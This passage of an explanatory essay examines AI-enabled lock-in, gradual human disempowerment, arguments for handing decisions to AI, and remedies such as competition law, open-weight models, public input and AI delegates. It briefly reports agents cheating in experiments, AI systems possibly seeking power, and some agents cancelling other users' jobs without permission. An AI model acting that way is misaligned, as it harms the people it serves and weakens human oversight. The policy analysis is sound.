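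Keeping several copies protects well against random errors. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the government compares the copies every year and repairs any damage. A majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, it would be about once in two billion years.

But copies don't protect against a mistake in the original or an insider who can alter all of them. The original would also have no information about events since its training. Somebody would have to describe the new situation to it, and could influence its ruling by leaving out inconvenient facts. The hardest part is probably training the AGI to have the right goal, since developers still often fail to get the behaviour they want from much simpler systems.

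MacAskill thinks rulers could start with much less than this. A government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This depends on the rulers getting better at staying in power. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and the risk halved in each later period, their chance of never losing it would be about 81%. At a constant 10% risk, they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and would almost certainly lose power eventually.

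Past regimes have faced rivals, changing values and unexpected events. MacAskill argues that advanced technology could weaken all three. A single dominant power would have no serious rivals, and weapons that made defence much easier than attack could preserve a balance between several powers. Leaders might live indefinitely or design successors who shared their values. Better forecasting would reduce surprises, and disruptive inventions would stop once there was almost nothing left to discover.

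Forecasting is the least convincing of these protections, because rulers can't prepare for a danger that neither they nor their AI systems have imagined. Society might also take a very long time to run out of discoveries, and any of them could help a rival or a rebellion. *Weak point in “most important century”*, from a series of essays that relies on the idea of lock-in, acknowledges that the series covers the idea briefly and without a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of that detail, but nobody has tested its design on an AGI or seen an institution run this way.

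MacAskill looks for events that could easily have gone differently and whose effects last for a large part of civilisation's future, even if the regime changes. For example, if the United States led the world after AGI, some of the values in its Constitution might shape the future permanently, even if its government changed greatly. He estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be will disappear this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

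These arguments apply more directly to lasting power concentration than to lasting gradual disempowerment. A dictator has a reason to build a system that preserves the regime. If no one is in charge, there may be nobody trying to preserve the system, and the loss of agency would last only if people remained dependent or uncompetitive. That could happen without a stable ruler. Horses never regained their place in transport, although many of the carmakers that displaced them went out of business. But people, unlike horses, can vote, own shares and ban technologies, so they would have to lose those powers too for the loss to be permanent.

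### Whether the loss would be bad

Many people value self-government as a safeguard, because voters who can remove a government can correct its mistakes and limit its abuses. Others think people have a right to run their own affairs even if someone else would do it better, just as a patient may refuse good medical advice. If self-government is only a safeguard, people would lose nothing by replacing it with something that protected them equally well.

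Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shared people's interests. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make major decisions. In his view, people whose AI systems reliably got them what they wanted would have more effective control than people who made every decision themselves and often failed.

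Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought) develops this case further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). The essay argues that AI could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle crises that move too quickly for human governments. AI systems should also be able to change their values in response to good moral arguments. Almost every past society practised something people now consider appalling, so making today's values permanent would probably preserve some terrible mistakes.

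The essay argues that before people hand over most of the important decisions to AI systems, they should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, reason well about philosophy, hold stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have succeeded at less important work such as running a company. It suggests testing philosophical ability by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks.

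This test would be hard to trust on the questions that matter most. Philosophers disagree about many of the questions AI would have to settle, so they couldn't simply mark its answers right or wrong. If an AI system reached a conclusion that horrified nearly everyone, people would have to decide whether it had found a moral truth or made a mistake. The essay's answer works only if people have already established that the system is good at philosophy.

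Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives a reason to expect AI to behave well. Developers can monitor AI systems constantly during training and reward kindness far more consistently than evolution or upbringing does in people. But the essay also warns that AI systems might still seek power. Training also rewards behaviour that merely looks good, and many agents in Vaid's experiments cheated once they saw that cheating worked.

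Bentham's Bulldog compares handing over decisions to electing representatives, who already decide most questions on voters' behalf. The comparison holds only as long as people can remove the AI. Voters who could dismiss an AI representative would keep considerable agency, but a permanent transfer would be closer to appointing a monarch whom everyone expected to be kind. In a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discuss several forms a handover could take, including elected AI representatives, and whether people should be able to take control back.

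The essay's strongest argument for accepting the loss is about digital minds, AI systems that might be conscious. If there were eventually billions of them for every human, a government that ignored their interests could cause enormous suffering. Giving them political rights might prevent this, but would leave humans a small minority of voters. The essay proposes a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. The argument depends largely on whether such minds would be conscious, and whether AI systems would protect them better than people would.

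People could lose control of society and still control their own lives. A reader replying to the essay on Forethought's newsletter points out that most people already have little say in the biggest political questions. Under a well-behaved AI government, they might still choose their work, friends and beliefs. People who care mainly about this freedom would have less reason to fear relative disempowerment, though they would still need a way to defend that freedom if the government changed.

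A commenter on a summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a peaceful succession could even be good if AI systems pursued goals of their own. Beren uses the European aristocracy as a warning, but the commenter says that most other people gained while it declined. The aristocrats often stayed comfortable, and the commenter suggests that humans could likewise live on their property under the protection of the law. The commenter adds that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. The commenter also compares AI systems to children, whom parents hope will become independent and pursue their own aims.

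Another commenter asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have made a law that kept humans out of their habitats. Laws protect weak people partly because stronger people rely on the same laws or may one day need them. AI systems might need property law to deal with each other, but they could write it without including humans. The aristocrats also lost power to people who could certainly enjoy what they gained, whereas if AI systems weren't conscious, a flourishing AI civilisation might contain nobody who benefited from it.

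Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handover of power to AI systems now would make a good one less likely later. But a handover might be irreversible, and people who waited could still hand over power once they had better evidence about whether AI systems were conscious and trustworthy.

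## Ways to keep control spread out and people involved

Some remedies are meant to stop a few companies or officials from controlling the most widely used AI systems, and others to keep ordinary people involved in important decisions, but few do both. For example, breaking up a dominant AI company would not help workers whose jobs its competitors automate.

### Competition law

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses can't easily avoid. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, including Android, Google Search and WhatsApp. None of the 23 is a standalone AI assistant, so for now the law affects assistants mainly through the phones, search engines and messaging apps they depend on.

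On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the order covers 11 features. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice while the phone is locked, let it see the screen, and have it operate other apps. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply. A second decision requires Google to sell anonymised search data to competitors, including chatbots that search the web. This starts in January 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026).

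These orders weaken the advantage Google gets from default placement, but they could help ChatGPT, the market leader, most. If Gemini lost five percentage points of website visits to ChatGPT, the concentration index calculated earlier would rise from about 3,918 to 4,280, whereas if it lost them to Claude, the index would fall to about 3,810. The Android order also lets more companies ask for continuous access to people's microphones and cameras.

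It is unclear whether the DMA could apply to ChatGPT directly. The law covers "virtual assistants", but the law firm Hausfeld notes in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that these must give access to other services or control connected devices. Lawmakers had Alexa and Siri in mind. A chatbot that books taxis might qualify, while one that only answers questions might not. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, notes that the European Commission can't designate an AI company as a gatekeeper if its product fits none of the listed categories. The Commission says in its *DMA Review* that it will consider designating some AI services as virtual assistants, but it proposes no change to the law.

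Ordinary competition law can fill some of the gap. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports that in June the Commission ordered Meta to let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether blocking them was illegal. Under new EU guidelines, a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. ChatGPT's share of website visits is higher than that, but a regulator would first have to define the market.

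In the main US case, which concerns Google Search, a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly and ordered it to share data and search results with competitors. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A committee overseeing the order says Google could share results with AI companies while preventing "grounding", or basing generated answers on those results (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Chatbot makers would gain much less from results they couldn't use for grounding. Google can still pay phone makers to be the default search engine, though several states want the appeals court to ban this (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

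### Data portability

People could leave an AI assistant more easily if they could take their saved conversations and preferences with them. EU data protection law gives people a right to a reusable copy of the data they have provided. That covers what someone typed into a chatbot, but probably not the notes the chatbot made about them, which may be more useful to a rival assistant. The US has no general federal right of this kind, although California and some other states have similar laws.

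The DMA goes further by making gatekeepers offer tools that transfer data on request. The European Commission counts more than 40 companies, most of them small, that have built services on these tools. This shows that developers will use such access, but not how many people switch because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't gatekeepers, so they don't have to offer such tools. Portability also creates a privacy risk, because a person's chat history may contain medical and family secrets that a second company would then hold too.

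### Public and open-weight models

A public model is one that a government or public institution pays for and controls. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, released one called Apertus in September 2025. They published its parameters and documented its training data, so outsiders can study where a slant in its answers came from. Public models can serve languages and uses that companies neglect, but few governments can spend as much as the leading developers. A public model could also give a government a new way to influence opinion, so it would need the independence that good public broadcasters have.

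Open-weight models spread control further, because a hospital or newspaper can run and adapt its own copy. The EU's AI Act exempts many of these models, though not the most capable ones, from some documentation duties. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

The main objection to releasing models for anyone to download is security. Users can train away a model's refusals, and its developer can't monitor its use or recall it. If the model can help plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, every criminal group with enough computing power gets that help. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which makes it harder for others to add that knowledge later. This works less well for cyberattacks because defenders and attackers need much the same programming skills.

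The strength of this objection depends on how far open models trail the leading ones. With a lag of about a year, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run comparable models privately. That helps far more with software, which companies can patch within weeks, than with biological weapons, because a year is too short to prepare a whole population for a new disease. Judging each release by what the model can do therefore makes more sense than treating all open-weight models alike.

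### Disclosure

If developers publish their specifications and system prompts, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer promised, which also makes quiet changes riskier. But publishing documents can't replace testing the model itself. Grok 4, for example, looked up Elon Musk's opinions even though its prompt didn't instruct it to. An auditor would need to ask each version the same questions and keep the answers.

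EU law requires more disclosure to regulators than to the public. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice calls for them to send regulators the specifications and system prompts of their most capable models. In the US, disclosing specifications or system prompts is mostly voluntary, apart from what federal agencies ask of their suppliers.

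The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which gives it additional duties under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online platforms. It is the first chatbot to be designated this way. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and users' wellbeing, pay for yearly outside audits, and give approved researchers access to data. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, so nobody knows yet how useful the audits will be. Researchers with regular access would be much better placed than ordinary users to detect a small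 political slant.

### Several viewpoints and public input

Developers can try to keep opinion from narrowing by having a model present several views. Suppose 70% of people support a policy and 30% oppose it. An assistant that always gave the majority view would never present the opposing view. One that gave each view in proportion to its support would present the opposing view in three conversations out of ten, but no single answer would contain both. An assistant could instead describe both views every time, but the developer would still have to decide which views were reasonable enough to include.

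A model can also be adapted to a community. An assistant trained with Indian writers might not have pushed the Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment towards Western subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues' theoretical model, in which several local systems do better than one global system, gives this approach some support. But a community's own assistant could confirm its members' mistakes, and no one has tested over several years whether such assistants keep a society's opinions more varied.

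Members of the public can also help write a model's specification. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the rules with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written, but the public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. The model trained on it was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less bias on nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

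The experiment shows that public input needn't make a model worse. But requiring broad support meant leaving out the most divisive rules, such as those on whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. Anthropic also decided what to do with the result, and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that the public should have a say at every stage of development, starting with whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Since few people are experts, it suggests letting the public deliberate with advisers or be represented by civil society groups.

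Public input can also be manipulated. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that someone has to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. An organiser could invite only allies or ask loaded questions. The method of combining votes can also reverse the result. Suppose 15 of 25 people want a rule and 10 don't. An organiser who sorts them into five groups of five can put three opponents in each of three groups. If each group decides by majority vote, the opponents win three groups to two.

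People can also change the public's values before anyone measures them. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with them, so an AI system that follows the values of living people would follow only the killer's. A milder case is more likely, in which an assistant shifts its users' opinions and its owner then surveys those users about how it should behave. Their answers would partly reflect the owner's own influence. Baum doesn't think all such influence is bad, since teaching ethics also changes people's values. He argues that designers need a separate standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they can't get it from the public's combined values, because the influence has already changed those values.

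### Human decisions, taxes and ownership

Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' ownership of assets. EU data protection law already gives people some rights to human intervention when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them. Such rules preserve jobs, expertise and a chance to object. They fail if reviewers approve everything, so a law would have to require that reviewers get enough time for each case and are regularly tested with planted errors. Even then, a company could comply by letting people choose only among options an AI system had selected.

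Taxing income from AI would address a different problem, which is that people could lose their wages. In the earlier example, a fall in the labour share to 5% reduced ordinary people's share of all income from 48% to 31.5%. Suppose they are nine-tenths of the population, and the government taxes all capital income at a rate *t* and pays everyone an equal amount. They would pay tax on their own capital income, which is 28.5% of all income, and receive nine-tenths of what the tax raised from the full 95%:

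net gain = (0.9 × 0.95 − 0.285)*t* = 0.57*t*

A rate of about 29% would restore their 48% share if owners didn't hide their income or move it abroad. It wouldn't restore the bargaining power that came with being needed at work. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

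Owning capital directly would make people less dependent on the government's annual budget. Russia tried this in 1992 by giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or lost them when investment funds failed, and a small group ended up controlling much of the country's industry, partly through other deals with the government. Davidson's idea of giving people investments and requiring them to live off the returns would prevent such sales. But someone who owns a few shares in each of thousands of companies has almost no say in how they are run, so broad ownership does more to protect people's incomes than their control.

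### AI delegates

Many of these remedies require people to keep up with decisions that AI systems make very quickly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and work fast enough to compete. A tenant's delegate could read every new housing proposal, negotiate the rent and object to an unfair clause. Davidson thinks giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests could fix many of the problems with overseeing an automated government.

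Experiments so far suggest that delegates would need a lot of help to work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five leading models in 77 situations where several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs a single agent served everyone, while in others each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The separate agents generally produced worse results for the group than the single agent did.

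In one test, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30%. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents using GPT or Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while agents using Opus 5 never did.

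In another test, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent acting for the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents for each user. With separate agents, the request almost always went to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47% to 67% of cases.

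Simple rules fixed some of these failures. When the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents found urgent appointments without abandoning the displaced patients 70.5% of the time. Better instructions raised this to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that in shared systems that develop without a designer, there may be nobody to set the rules.

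These results are a good reason not to assume that the public will be well served if each person has their own delegate. They are a weaker argument for putting one agent in charge of everyone, because the single agent in the experiments was neutral, while a real one would belong to a company or government that could use it to favour itself. People might also accept a somewhat less efficient clinic or budget in return for having an agent on their side.

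Even excellent AI delegates couldn't do everything that political participation does. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that democracy needs both delegation, which lets governments use expertise, and participation, through which people learn about public life and show how strongly they feel. When a thousand people give up a Saturday to march, they show that they care. Messages from their AI delegates would be very little evidence of that, because sending them takes almost no effort.

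### Why limits are hard to keep

Limits on AI usually cost money, so anyone who evades them can save money. Suppose a rule requiring human review costs a company $10 million a year, and regulators catch one evader in five. The fine has to exceed $50 million before obeying is cheaper. If AI becomes so much faster than people that the same review costs $100 million in lost business, the fine has to exceed $500 million. An unchanged rule can therefore stop working as AI improves.

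Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies. They hope limits would buy time for better solutions, but admit that nobody has a convincing vision of how very capable AI and human influence could coexist. Subsidies for human work would be harder to evade than bans, because companies would have a reason to claim them, but someone would have to keep funding them.

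Spreading control out can also make it harder to agree on limits. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to restrict its AI, three developers would all keep it 86% of the time, and a hundred would do so less than 1% of the time. But if there were only three developers, they would have enormous power over everyone else. Competition law may also keep them from coordinating, since it often forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they sell. The conflict between spreading control and limiting AI is sharpest for open-weight models, because anyone who is free to modify a model is also free to remove its limits.

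Governments can reduce this conflict by setting a few strict rules for the small number of companies that train the most capable models, and leaving decisions about a model's opinions and manner to many developers, communities and users. These rules would still give regulators considerable power, so courts and legislatures would have to be able to check them.

### Acting now or later

Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, and whoever was behind it would fight back. A slow loss of influence would leave more time to respond. In the most extreme case, where everyone was losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to act. The DMA's definition of virtual assistants gives this view some support. Lawmakers wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and it is now unclear whether the definition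 covers ChatGPT, the most popular AI assistant in the world.

One reply is that people may notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to use their growing wealth to resist regulation, and states to gain new ways of influencing what citizens believe. Opposition could therefore weaken even as evidence of the problem grows.

Laws also take years to have an effect. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024, and Android users will get equal access to rival assistants in mid-2027. A government that needed the same six and a half years would have to see the warning signs at least that long before the damage became irreversible. The order to reopen WhatsApp came much faster because the Commission already had the legal power to issue it.

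It is probably better to prepare early and delay the most expensive restrictions. Before anyone knows how serious the problem will be, governments can give regulators emergency powers, archive models' answers and keep enough skilled officials to run essential services. These measures cost relatively little and would be useful even if Davidson is right. Banning AI from whole occupations would cost far more, and today's weak evidence of job losses doesn't justify it.
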